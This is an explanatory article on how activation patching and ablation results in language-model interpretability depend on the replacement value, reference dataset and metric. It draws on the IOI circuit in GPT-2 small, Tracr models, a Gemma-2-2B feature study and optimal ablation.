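# How patching and ablation results depend on corruption method, baseline and metric

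## How patching and ablation experiments work

Researchers use activation patching and ablation to find which parts of a neural network matter for a particular behavior. They run the network, replace the output of one internal part with something else, and measure how much the final output changes. If replacing that part turns a correct answer into a wrong one, the part probably contributed to the correct answer. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained models. Activation patching is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis.

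### The parts of a transformer

A language model such as GPT-2 processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. GPT-2 is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. The model first converts each token into a vector, called the token's embedding, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text.

From there on, every token position has its own running total, the residual stream. Each layer reads the total, computes something from it and adds the result back. The residual stream does no processing of its own, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel between layers. At the end of a model with L layers it holds a plain sum, which *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) gives in essentially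 this form:

$$x^{L} = x^{0} + \sum_{l} a^{l} + \sum_{l} m^{l}$$

Here x⁰ is the embedding, and aˡ and mˡ are the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks in layer l.

An attention block contains several attention heads that work in parallel, and each adds its output to the residual stream. Heads are the only components that move information between token positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to the current and earlier tokens (its attention pattern) and moves information from the tokens with high weights. The head computes these weights by matching a query vector at the receiving position against key vectors at those positions. Value vectors contain the information the head moves. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer is a small feedforward network that processes each position separately. Its hidden units are called neurons.

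After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their total. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes this step as producing the probability distribution for the next token. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 1 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

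Each component adds a separate term to a sum, so a researcher can replace one term and let the rest of the computation proceed. The replacement affects the output directly, because the term feeds into the logits, and indirectly, because every later layer takes the changed sum as input and may compute something different from it. Ordinary patching measures both effects together.

### Activation patching in three runs

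Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure with a question about landmarks. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", with the answer "Paris". The corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", with the answer "Rome". The experiment takes three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations, meaning the outputs of the components under study.
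2. In the corrupted run, the researcher gives the model "The Colosseum is in" and records the output.
3. In the patched run, the researcher gives the model "The Colosseum is in" again, but overwrites one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run. Everything after that component recomputes as usual.

If the patched model shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries some of the information that separates the two prompts. To put a number on the shift, the researcher scores all three runs with the same metric and scales the result:

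$$\text{patching effect} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

Suppose the metric is the logit difference, the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome", and it equals 5 in the clean run, −5 in the corrupted run and −3 in the patched run. The patching effect is (−3 + 5) / (5 + 5) = 0.2, so patching this one component restored a fifth of the gap. A value of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value. The effect can also fall outside this range. For example, it is negative when a patch pushes the model further towards "Rome".

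Researchers usually repeat the patched run for every component of a given type and average the results over many prompt pairs. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so a full sweep over its heads takes 144 patched runs per prompt pair. The components with large values in the resulting grid are candidates for closer study.

The grid reflects only what differs between the two prompts. Both landmark prompts are in English and call for a place name, so a component that tracks only the language of the text gives nearly the same output for each, and patching it has almost no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching between "The Colosseum is in" and its Italian equivalent would pick out the components that represent the language, and might not affect recall of the fact.

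Patching can go in either direction. Denoising inserts clean activations into a corrupted run, while noising inserts corrupted activations into a clean run.

### Ablation

Ablation replaces a component's activation to remove the information it carries. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt with one component ablated and checks how the output changes. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros, mean ablation with its average over a dataset, and resample ablation with its value on another prompt. These replacements remove different amounts of information, and the choice among them can determine whether a component appears to matter.

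Patching and ablation overlap, and the literature has no agreed boundary between them. Heimersheim and Nanda count zero and mean ablation as patching techniques, while Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, treat activation patching as a kind of ablation. Patching a corrupted activation into a clean run is the same operation as resample ablation.

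### The indirect object identification task

Much of the evidence on how method affects results comes from one task in one small model. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct completion is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). S1 and S2 are the first and second occurrences of the subject ("John"), and IO is the indirect object ("Mary").

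Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates, drawing names from a list of 100 English first names. They chose only single-token words so that positions line up across prompts. Across 100,000 examples, the logit for IO exceeded the logit for S by 3.56 on average, and IO ranked above S in 99.3% of cases.

Even this baseline depends on the scoring method. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a study of GPT-2 small's errors on IOI, reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The two figures need not conflict, because a model can rank "Mary" above "John" and still rank another word above both. Wang and colleagues found that IO received an average probability of only 49%.

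One way to solve the task is to find the names, discard any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues reported a circuit of 26 attention heads that does roughly this. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers say performs a behaviour. The table lists the heads in "layer.head" notation, which counts from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9 and the last layer is layer 11.

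| Group | Heads | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the subject from S1 to the token just after it |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from S2 back to S1 and signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Give the same signal by another route, attending from S2 to the token after S1 |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Attend from the last token to S2 and steer the Name Movers away from the subject |
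| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend from the last token to IO and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names like the Name Movers, but lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little normally, but take over when the Name Movers are absent |

In the example sentence, the Duplicate Token and Induction heads detect the repeated name at the second "John". The S-Inhibition heads move this signal to the last token, "to", where it changes the Name Movers' queries. As a result, the Name Movers attend mostly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59 across the dataset, and copy that name into the output.

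Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the logits with path patching, a more selective form of activation patching. In path patching, a head's replaced output reaches only one chosen destination, and all other heads keep their outputs from the original prompt. The replacement activations came from an ABC corruption, which fills the template with three unrelated names and repeats none of them. Wang and colleagues first searched for heads that act directly on the logits and found the Name Movers and their negative counterparts. They then searched for heads that influence the Name Movers' queries and found the S-Inhibition heads. They found the earlier groups by tracing further back.

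Wang and colleagues found the Backup Name Movers while checking whether they had missed any heads that do the same job as the Name Movers. When they ablated all three Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads changed their output and made up for most of the loss. Judged by the final score alone, the Name Movers would have seemed almost irrelevant. The researchers classified eight heads as Backup Name Movers because they were outside the other groups and had an effect above 2%, a cut-off the researchers describe as arbitrary.

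The circuit also leaves out the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues did not intervene on in their main experiments. In a side experiment, ablating the first MLP layer alone made the model favour the wrong name, and ablating all the later MLP layers together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The 26-head circuit therefore describes only the attention heads' part in the task when the MLP layers work normally.

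### The choices in every experiment

The IOI study could have proceeded differently at almost every step. Miller and colleagues break the method of a circuit experiment into six choices:

- Granularity is the size of the units: whole layers, attention heads and MLPs, single neurons, or finer features.
- Component type settles whether the researcher replaces a node, an edge or a branch. Replacing a node changes a component's output for everything downstream. Replacing an edge changes it for one later component only, and a branch is an entire path from input to output.
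- Replacement value is what goes in: zeros, a mean, an activation from another prompt, or an activation from a run with random noise added to its input.
- Token positions may be all positions in the prompt or only selected ones, such as S2.
- Direction is whether the experiment destroys the clean signal or restores it.
- Set is whether the researcher intervenes on the proposed circuit or on its complement, the rest of the model.

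What counts as success depends on the direction of the intervention and the set of components it changes. Ablating the circuit on a clean prompt should destroy the behaviour, while ablating its complement should preserve it. Restoring the circuit's clean activations on a corrupted prompt should bring the behaviour back, while restoring the complement's should not.

Miller and colleagues treat the metric as a separate choice. Common options are the logit difference, the probability of the correct answer, accuracy, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's whole output distribution has moved from the original.

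Miller and colleagues then classified seven earlier papers by the six choices. These were the IOI study and papers on gender bias (Vig et al.), factual recall (Meng et al.), automated circuit discovery (Conmy et al.), completing Python documentation (Heimersheim and Janiak), comparing years (Hanna et al.), and recalling which sport an athlete plays (Nanda et al.).

| Study | Granularity | Component type | Replacement value | Token positions | Direction | Set |
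|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | Heads, neurons | Node | Clean activation | All | Restore | Circuit |
| Factual recall | Layers | Node | Clean activation | Selected | Restore | Circuit |
| IOI | Heads | Path to find the circuit, node to test it | Mean | Selected | Ablate | Complement |
| Automated discovery | Heads, MLPs | Edge | Corrupted activation | All | Ablate | Complement |
| Python documentation | Heads | Node | Clean activation | Selected to find the circuit, all to test it | Restore | Circuit |
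| Comparing years | Heads, MLPs | Path | Corrupted activation | All | Ablate | Complement |
| Athletes' sports | Heads, MLPs | Path | Corrupted activation | Selected | Ablate | Complement |

No two of the seven studies used the same method, though the studies of years and of athletes differ only in token positions. Every study that restored clean activations did so inside the circuit, and every study that ablated did so outside it, so direction and set did not vary independently. Even so, the methods differ enough that scores from different papers are not directly comparable, even when the metric is the same.

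The choice of method matters because different methods can pick out different components, as Zhang and Nanda found. Miller and colleagues argue that the IOI researchers might have arrived at a different circuit if they had used a different method. A few of the choices have a right answer. For instance, Miller and colleagues hold that if researchers define a circuit as a set of edges, they should test it by ablating edges. For most other choices, several options are defensible, and it remains unclear when choosing a different one changes which components appear to matter.

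## What zero, mean and resample ablation each remove

What zero, mean and resample ablation leave in place depends on which part of an activation stays the same from prompt to prompt and which part changes. A component's activation on a prompt x splits into those two parts:

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Here μ is the average activation over a set of reference prompts, and δ(x) is the deviation from that average on prompt x. In the IOI task, for example, every prompt calls for a name, so a head's μ could encode that a name comes next. The correct name differs between prompts, so any information about it must be in δ(x).

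- Zero ablation removes both μ and δ(x).
- Mean ablation removes δ(x) and keeps μ.
- Resample ablation also keeps μ and removes δ(x), but it adds δ(x′), the deviation that belongs to the other prompt, x′.

Miller and colleagues consider mean and resample ablation more principled than zero ablation because both delete what varies across the prompts and preserve what is constant. This lets a researcher study a narrow task and ignore generic processing, such as that of grammar. Zero ablation also deletes the constant information, so a large drop in performance may mean only that the component supplies information the model needs on every prompt.

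Zero is also an arbitrary reference point, as Wang and colleagues noted in the IOI study. In GPT-2, the value vectors of each head include a fixed bias. Because a head's attention weights add up to 1, this bias adds the same vector to the head's output at every position of every prompt. Moving that vector from the head to the bias of the whole attention block would leave the model's predictions unchanged, but it would change the effect of zero-ablating the head. The effects of mean and resample ablation would stay the same, because the replacement value would shift by the same amount as the activation.

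Zeros may also disturb later layers just because the model never produced them in training. Instead of using zeros or averages, researchers can search for the constant that reduces the model's performance least.

### Two heads whose ranking reverses

An example with invented numbers shows how the choice can change which component looks more important. It reuses the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts and the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome".

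Head A adds 4 to this logit difference on clean prompts and 2 on corrupted prompts. Each total combines a constant 3, which doesn't depend on the landmark, with a further 1 that is added on clean prompts and subtracted on corrupted ones. Head B adds 2 on clean prompts and subtracts 2 on corrupted prompts. If the reference set contains equal numbers of both, the average contributions are 3 for head A and 0 for head B.

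The table shows how much ablating each head lowers the clean run's logit difference, assuming the rest of the model does not change in response.

| Ablation | Effect of head A | Effect of head B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4 − 0 = 4 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Mean | 4 − 3 = 1 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Resample | 4 − 2 = 2 | 2 − (−2) = 4 |

Head A appears twice as important as head B under zero ablation, but half as important under mean or resample ablation. All six numbers are correct. Head A contributes 4 to the score for "Paris", but it would still contribute 3 if the prompt mentioned the Colosseum instead. A researcher who wants to know how the model tells the two landmarks apart should therefore study head B first, though explaining the model's entire preference for "Paris" also requires including head A.

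If someone moved head A's constant 3 into the attention block's bias, the model's predictions would stay the same, but the effect of zero-ablating head A would fall from 4 to 1. Head B would rank first under all three methods.

In this example, the effects of resample ablation are twice those of mean ablation because the replacement always comes from the opposite kind of prompt. If the researcher drew replacements at random from the whole reference set, half would come from clean prompts and have no effect. The average effects would then be 1 and 2, as under mean ablation.

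### What mean ablation depends on

Mean ablation is underspecified unless the researcher states which prompts are averaged. If the average in the landmark example covers only clean prompts, the replacement equals the original activation, and ablating either head has no effect. If it covers only corrupted prompts, the effects are 2 and 4, as under resampling. An average over general text could give another result. For example, if head A contributes nothing to the "Paris" score on typical text, replacing its output with that average gives an effect of 4, as under zero ablation.

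In the IOI study, Wang and colleagues averaged activations over ABC prompts, which repeat no name, because an average over normal IOI prompts would have preserved the information that some name had occurred before.

Mean ablation can use a separate mean for each token position or a single mean for all positions. Separate means preserve whatever is constant at each position. When prompts share a template, this can include the position itself and the grammatical role of the word there. A single mean inserts the same vector everywhere, so it also removes the differences between positions. According to Miller and colleagues, the IOI study used per-position means, with about seven examples per sentence template.

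Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's measured faithfulness under mean ablation rose steadily as they averaged over more ABC prompts. They hypothesize that a mean over a few prompts is noisy and pushes the model towards particular wrong answers, while a mean over many prompts only removes the information. With only one prompt in the average, mean ablation is the same as resample ablation.

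### Why resampling favours a particular wrong answer

A resampled activation comes from another real prompt with its own answer. If the component represents the answer, patching in this activation gives the model evidence for the other prompt's answer.

A test of factual recall on Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, shows the effect clearly. Each prompt names an athlete and asks for their sport, which is always football, baseball or basketball. Each clean prompt is paired with a corrupted version that names an athlete from a different sport. For example, one clean prompt asks about Phil Simms, a football player, and its corrupted version asks about Babe Ruth, a baseball player. The metric is the share of prompts on which the correct sport has the highest logit of the three, so random guessing would score 33%.

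When Miller and colleagues mean-ablated the entire model, accuracy was roughly 33%, as expected of a model with no information about the athlete. With resample ablation, accuracy was 0%, because the ablated model did have information about an athlete, but always one from the wrong sport.

When Miller and colleagues kept the published circuit for this task intact and ablated everything outside it, accuracy was again much lower with resample ablation (0%) than with mean ablation, which the original study had used. Ablating the circuit itself destroyed performance under both methods, which suggests that it contains the part of the model responsible for recalling the sport. The 0% result alone would suggest that the circuit plays no part in recall. The original study had aimed only to locate the recall step and had not claimed to find a complete circuit. Resample ablation also gave lower scores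 than mean ablation in the IOI circuit test.

Researchers can choose the other prompt to test an explanation of what a component does. In causal scrubbing, a method for such tests, the replacement activation comes from a prompt that should make no difference if the explanation is right. Miller and colleagues give the example of a component that supposedly detects whether a number is even. The researcher replaces its activation with the value from another even number. If the output changes, the component does more than detect evenness.

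### A model with a known program

In a trained model, nobody knows the true circuit in advance, so it is hard to tell which ablation has identified the right components. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, avoids this problem by converting a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, which then carries out the program exactly. Conmy and colleagues used two Tracr models to test algorithms that find circuits automatically, and Miller and colleagues later re-examined those tests.

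The X-Proportion model reads a string and outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the correct outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4. The model has two layers with one attention head each, but the program does not need the first layer's head or the second layer's MLP. That leaves four parts for a circuit to connect: the input, the first MLP, the second-layer head and the output.

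One possible connection runs directly from the input to the second-layer head. The model uses this connection only for the position of each character, which does not depend on what the characters are.

If a researcher replaces the signal on this edge with its value from another string, the head receives the same positional information as before and the output does not change, so the edge is not part of the circuit under resample ablation. Replacing the signal with zeros removes the positional information, so the edge is part of the circuit under zero ablation. Mean ablation could agree with either result, depending on whether the researcher uses a separate mean for each position, which preserves the positional information, or a single mean over all positions, which destroys it.

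Conmy and colleagues included this edge in the "ground truth" circuit, because they defined the ground truth as the edges that the model needs under zero ablation. They then scored three algorithms against it:

- ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) works backwards from the output, ablates each edge in turn, and removes the edges that make little difference.
- Subnetwork Probing uses gradient descent to learn a mask over the components. It tries to ablate as many of them as possible while keeping the output distribution close to the original.
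- Head Importance Scoring uses gradients to estimate how much ablating each component would change the output.

All three algorithms used resample ablation or an approximation to it. Resampling an edge that carries only positions has no measurable effect, so the edge appears useless. The more accurately an algorithm measures the effect of resampling, the more clearly it rejects the edge, and the scoring counts this as a mistake. None of the three fully recovered the ground truth on X-Proportion.

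Miller and colleagues redefined the ground truth as the edges that the model needs under resample ablation. They also modified Subnetwork Probing and Head Importance Scoring, which originally scored components rather than edges. Conmy and colleagues had converted those component scores into circuits by including every edge between two important components, even though such an edge can itself be unimportant.

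After these changes, each of the three algorithms selected every true edge and no others at some threshold, both on X-Proportion and on the second Tracr model, which reverses a sequence. The improvement of Subnetwork Probing and Head Importance Scoring over their original results reflects both changes. ACDC already ablated edges, so its improvement came from the new ground truth.

Benchmarks for circuit discovery often measure how well an algorithm recovers a circuit that earlier researchers identified by hand. Miller and colleagues warn that this comparison can mislead if the researchers used a different ablation method from the algorithm's. A low score could mean that the algorithm is poor, or that it found the right circuit for its own ablation method.

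### How the ablation partly defines the task

Even when the program behind X-Proportion is known, whether the disputed edge belongs to the circuit depends on whether the task includes working out each character's position. Zero ablation gives the right circuit if it does, and resample ablation gives the right one if the researcher takes positions as given. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts alone does not determine a best circuit, because the ablation method partly determines the task.

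They apply the same reasoning to IOI. Researchers should use zero ablation if they want the circuit to include the mechanism by which GPT-2 recognises that a name should come next, and mean ablation if they take that as given and want to know only how the model picks the right name.

Once a researcher has specified the task precisely, some ablations are plainly wrong for it. When Miller and colleagues presented the work on an online forum, a commenter argued that a clear enough question has a correct kind of ablation. The commenter's example was that someone who wants to know how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch should use zero ablation. One of the researchers agreed, replying that this was what they had meant by saying that the ablation determines the task.

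The commenter also doubted that anyone would want mean ablation except as an approximation to resample ablation that takes less compute. The researcher replied that resampling takes no more compute, since both methods replace one activation with another. The researcher added that mean ablation has the advantage of not biasing the model towards a particular corrupted output, as resampling does.

It turned out that the two had different procedures in mind. The commenter was thinking of running the model with many different replacements and averaging the results. If f(x, y) is the model's output when the circuit processes the clean prompt x and all other components have the corrupted activations y, three quantities are possible:

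$$f(x, \mathbb{E}[y]) \qquad\qquad f(x, y) \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[f(x, y)]$$

One commenter regarded mean ablation and resample ablation with one replacement as low-compute attempts to approximate the average output over all replacements.

If the output depends linearly on y, mean ablation gives the same result as resample ablation averaged over all replacements. Transformers are not linear, so the two can differ. Suppose y is a single number that equals 2 on half of the corrupted prompts and −2 on the other half, and it feeds into a neuron that passes on positive numbers and outputs 0 for negative ones. The neuron's average output over all replacements is 1. With mean ablation, the neuron receives 0 and outputs 0. With a single replacement, it outputs either 2 or 0. Averaging over repeated runs with different replacements would approach 1, but each run takes another pass through the model.

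The commenter's argument is sound if the replacements represent the whole range of relevant prompts, but in many experiments they don't. Every corrupted prompt in the sports task has a different answer from its clean prompt, so averaging over more replacements of that kind would still give an accuracy near 0%. Mean ablation gave the 33% expected from a model with no information about the athlete, so it can be the better choice when all the available replacements favour wrong answers.

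In another comment in the thread, a reader criticised the advice on IOI. Mean ablation over ordinary web text, the reader pointed out, should work just as well as zero ablation for finding the mechanism that recognises the need for a name, since most web text does not call for one at that point. The reader added that "mean ablation" is underspecified without a dataset. One of the researchers conceded that the wording had been imprecise. The choice of reference prompts therefore partly defines the task, as does the type of replacement.

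### A reversal in Gemma-2-2B

In May 2026, an independent researcher reported on a forum that two ablation methods gave opposite results for a single attention head in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The experiment concerned induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern, such as predicting "B" after "A B … A".

The researcher first trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after layer 12. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few learned features. This one had 16,384 features, 100 of which could be active at a time. To find a feature related to induction, the researcher compared each feature's average activation on 2,000 synthetic "A B … A" sequences with its average on matched control sequences.

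The top-scoring feature responded to the second occurrence of a recently repeated word, such as the second "Never" in "Never stop. Never break." The researcher then ablated the heads in layer 12 one at a time and measured the feature's activation. Mean ablation used each head's average output over the same synthetic sequences. The table gives the change in activation for the four heads with reported results.

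| Ablated head in layer 12 | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Head 3 | −57% | +7% |
| Head 6 | −12% | +1% |
| Head 0 | −19% | +4% |
| Head 2 | about 0% | +14% |

The zero-ablation column suggests that head 3 drives the feature. The researcher had drafted an account of a simple circuit, with one head and one feature, before trying mean ablation. In the mean-ablation column, ablating any one of the four heads does not reduce the feature at all.

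The researcher's explanation is that head outputs are never exactly zero in training, so the model responds to zero unpredictably. A further possibility is that the feature depends more on head 3's average output, μ, than on how that output varies, δ(x). The two interventions on the head differ only in whether μ remains in place, and the feature fell sharply without it and rose slightly with it. However, every sequence in the average contained a repeated token, so μ may have included some of the signal that a token had occurred before. If so, mean ablation would have preserved the information it was supposed to remove. Averaging over ordinary text instead would help separate these explanations.

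Another feature in the experiment, which responded to parallel and repeated phrasing, fell by about 30% whether the researcher zero-ablated or mean-ablated head 6.

The evidence comes from only one model, one layer and one autoencoder size. The general pattern held across three training runs of the autoencoder, but the percentages come from a single run, and the sequences were synthetic. The researcher did not test resample ablation. The mean-ablation result also does not rule out that several heads each contribute a little, or that other heads compensate when one is missing. The case shows that a claim about a single head can depend entirely on the ablation method, but not how often this happens.

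### Circuits that passed the same check

In a larger study, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found much closer agreement between zero and mean ablation. They asked whether a task's circuit is consistent, meaning that the same components matter from one example to the next, and whether it is specific to that task. The study covered six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, IOI and multiple-choice science questions, and used models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and OLMo families.

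The May 2026 version of the paper used zero ablation throughout and found that circuits of attention heads and MLP layers were fairly consistent but not specific. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, ablating the addition circuit lowered addition accuracy by 99 percentage points, and ablating the circuits for other tasks also lowered addition accuracy by 99 points on average.

The use of zero ablation casts doubt on this result. If MLP layers supply a constant signal that every task needs, replacing them with zeros would damage every task, and the circuits would seem shared even if the parts that vary were specific to each task. How the circuits were found adds to the doubt. Li and Subramani scored each component by multiplying the difference between its clean and corrupted activations by a gradient. A component with the same activation on both prompts scores zero, so the scores don't reflect constant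 information, but zero ablation removes it. The Tracr tests had the same kind of mismatch.

In a later revision, the researchers repeated the ablation tests with mean ablation, using a separate mean for each token position over corrupted prompts. Two measurements depended on ablation. Necessity compares the damage from ablating the circuit with the damage from ablating a random set of the same size:

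$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without random set} - \text{accuracy without circuit}}{\text{accuracy of intact model}}$$

The specificity gap is the accuracy lost on a task from ablating its own circuit, minus the average loss from ablating the other tasks' circuits. The revision covers circuits of individual neurons as well as circuits of heads and MLP layers, and compares two gradient-based scoring methods, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) and RelP (relevance patching). The table gives averages over five models and six tasks, with the specificity gap in percentage points.

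| Units and scoring method | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP layers, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The findings on necessity and specificity held under mean ablation. With EAP-IG, circuits of heads and MLP layers were still almost entirely unspecific, with a gap of only 1.6 points, so the constant signal that zero ablation removes does not explain why their effects overlap. Neuron circuits were still much more specific, and their gap was somewhat larger than under zero ablation. This could be because zero ablation removes a constant signal that many tasks share, which would damage other tasks too and narrow the gap.

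Agreement was weaker for some individual models. For the neuron circuits that RelP found in the two Llama models, necessity fell from 0.48 and 0.49 under zero ablation to 0.39 and 0.36 under mean ablation. The finding on consistency did not need this check, because the researchers measured consistency by counting how often components recur across examples, which involves no ablation. Li and Subramani describe resample ablation but did not run it, so the results do not show whether the findings hold under all three methods.

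This study may have been more robust than the experiment on the Gemma feature partly because of how it measured effects. Necessity and the specificity gap both compare two ablations of the same type, so damage that zeros cause regardless of the circuit partly cancels out. The Gemma experiment compared each ablated head with the intact model, so any such damage counted in full towards the head's apparent effect.

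## Optimal ablation and other chosen baselines

Replacing a component's activation with zero, an average or an activation from another prompt can damage a model in ways that have little to do with the information removed. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, therefore proposed optimal ablation, which sets the component to the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to the originals.

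### How the method finds the constant

Let M(x) be the model's output distribution on prompt x, and let M(x; a) be its output when a constant a replaces the component's activation. The optimal constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(M(x;a),\, M(x))\big]$$

L is a loss that compares the two outputs, usually the KL divergence, and the expectation is over the task's prompts. The expected loss at a* is the component's loss gap. A gap of zero means that some constant works as well as the component itself.

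No formula gives a* directly, so Li and Janson search for it by gradient descent. They start from the component's mean over the task prompts, run the model on a batch of prompts with that constant in place, and adjust the constant to lower the loss. The model's weights stay fixed. If the search doesn't reach the best constant, the measured gap is too large.

Mean ablation is a special case of optimal ablation. If the output were a linear function of the activation and the loss were squared error, the mean would be the best constant to replace the activation with.

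### Why the lowest loss might be the right one

Li and Janson want to know how well the model could have done on the task without the component. They argue that replacing the component's output can hurt performance in two ways. It deletes the component's information about the prompt, and it can also "spoof" later layers by feeding them false information. Those layers may then process the prompt as if it were a different one, or they may receive a mix of signals that no training input produced.

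Any replacement that does not depend on the prompt deletes all the information the component carried about the prompt. Since all such replacements delete the same information, its loss cannot explain why some do more damage than others. Li and Janson attribute the difference to spoofing and conclude that the least damaging replacement gives the best measure of importance. They call this measure canonical "in a certain sense", but concede that there may be no rigorous way to show that any one measure of importance is correct.

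The optimal loss gap is a lower bound for all replacements of this kind. Zero and mean ablation each insert one constant, so neither can beat the best constant. Resampling inserts values at random. If g(a) is the expected loss with constant a, the loss from resampling is an average of g over many values, and an average cannot be lower than the minimum:

$$\mathbb{E}_a[g(a)] \ge \min_a g(a)$$

The proof does not cover replacements from a matched corrupted prompt. An IOI prompt with only the names changed has the same template as the original, so its activations still carry information about the original prompt.

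To illustrate the bound, suppose a model can answer only "Paris" or "Rome", and a single component determines which. It sets the logit difference to 4.6 on Eiffel Tower prompts and −4.6 on Colosseum prompts, which makes the model 99% confident of the right city. The table gives the loss gap, as a KL divergence, for two datasets. Resampling draws replacements from the whole dataset.

| Ablation | Half Eiffel Tower, half Colosseum | 90% Eiffel Tower, 10% Colosseum |
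|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Mean | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Resample | 2.25 | 0.81 |
| Optimal | 0.64 | 0.29 |

With balanced data, the best constant is 0, which makes both cities equally likely. Resampling increases the loss by over three times as much because half the replacements make the model assign a high probability to the wrong city. With unbalanced data, the best constant gives "Paris" a probability of 89%, while the mean overshoots to 98%. The optimal gap falls by more than half, although the component works exactly as before. The constant encodes which answer is more common, though it contains no information about the individual prompt.

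### Loss gaps on the IOI task

Li and Janson compared six ways of replacing the activations of each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers in GPT-2 small. Resampling takes the activation from a random IOI prompt, which may have a different template, while counterfactual ablation takes it from a matched ABC prompt. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of the components agrees with the counterfactual ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement.

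| Replacement | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over ABC prompts | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, using a better constant removes about two thirds of the damage from mean ablation and almost nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation. The median component has nearly the same gap under counterfactual and optimal ablation, but the average gap is eight times larger under counterfactual ablation, so at most half of the components account for almost all of the difference.

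The high rank correlation supports optimal ablation only if the counterfactual ranking is a good standard. Li and Janson consider counterfactual ablation the best of the earlier methods at isolating deletion, but they argue that optimal ablation may be more accurate. Where the two rankings differ, the correlation doesn't show which is right.

### Effects on circuits and factual recall

Li and Janson developed Uniform Gradient Sampling to find circuits. It learns the probability that each edge belongs to the circuit and can train the ablation constants at the same time. ACDC cannot practically use optimal ablation, because the best constants change with every edge it removes and would need retraining each time.

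When GPT-2 small is represented as a graph with 32,491 edges and the IOI circuit keeps 1,000 of them, optimal ablation of the rest gives a loss 32% lower than counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than mean ablation and 88% lower than resample ablation. Small circuits therefore appear to explain much more of the behaviour when optimised constants replace everything else.

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand also compared better with automatically found circuits under optimal ablation. Under the other three ablations, automatically found circuits with fewer edges had losses 84–85% below that of the manual circuit. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size was only 29% better. Li and Janson take this as evidence for their method, since researchers chose the manual circuit by carefully studying the mechanism. This inference depends on the manual circuit containing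 the important components.

Meng and colleagues studied factual recall with an activation patching experiment that corrupts the embeddings of the prompt's subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", with Gaussian noise. Li and Janson replaced the noise with an optimised constant and tested GPT-2 XL on prompts they had not used to train the constant. The noise reduced the average probability of the correct answer from 30.6% to 12.3%, and the constant reduced it to 8.7%.

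The constant separated the layers more sharply than noise did. With the constant, restoring attention layers 30–34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas no window of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2% with noise. For windows centred on layers 15–23, average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

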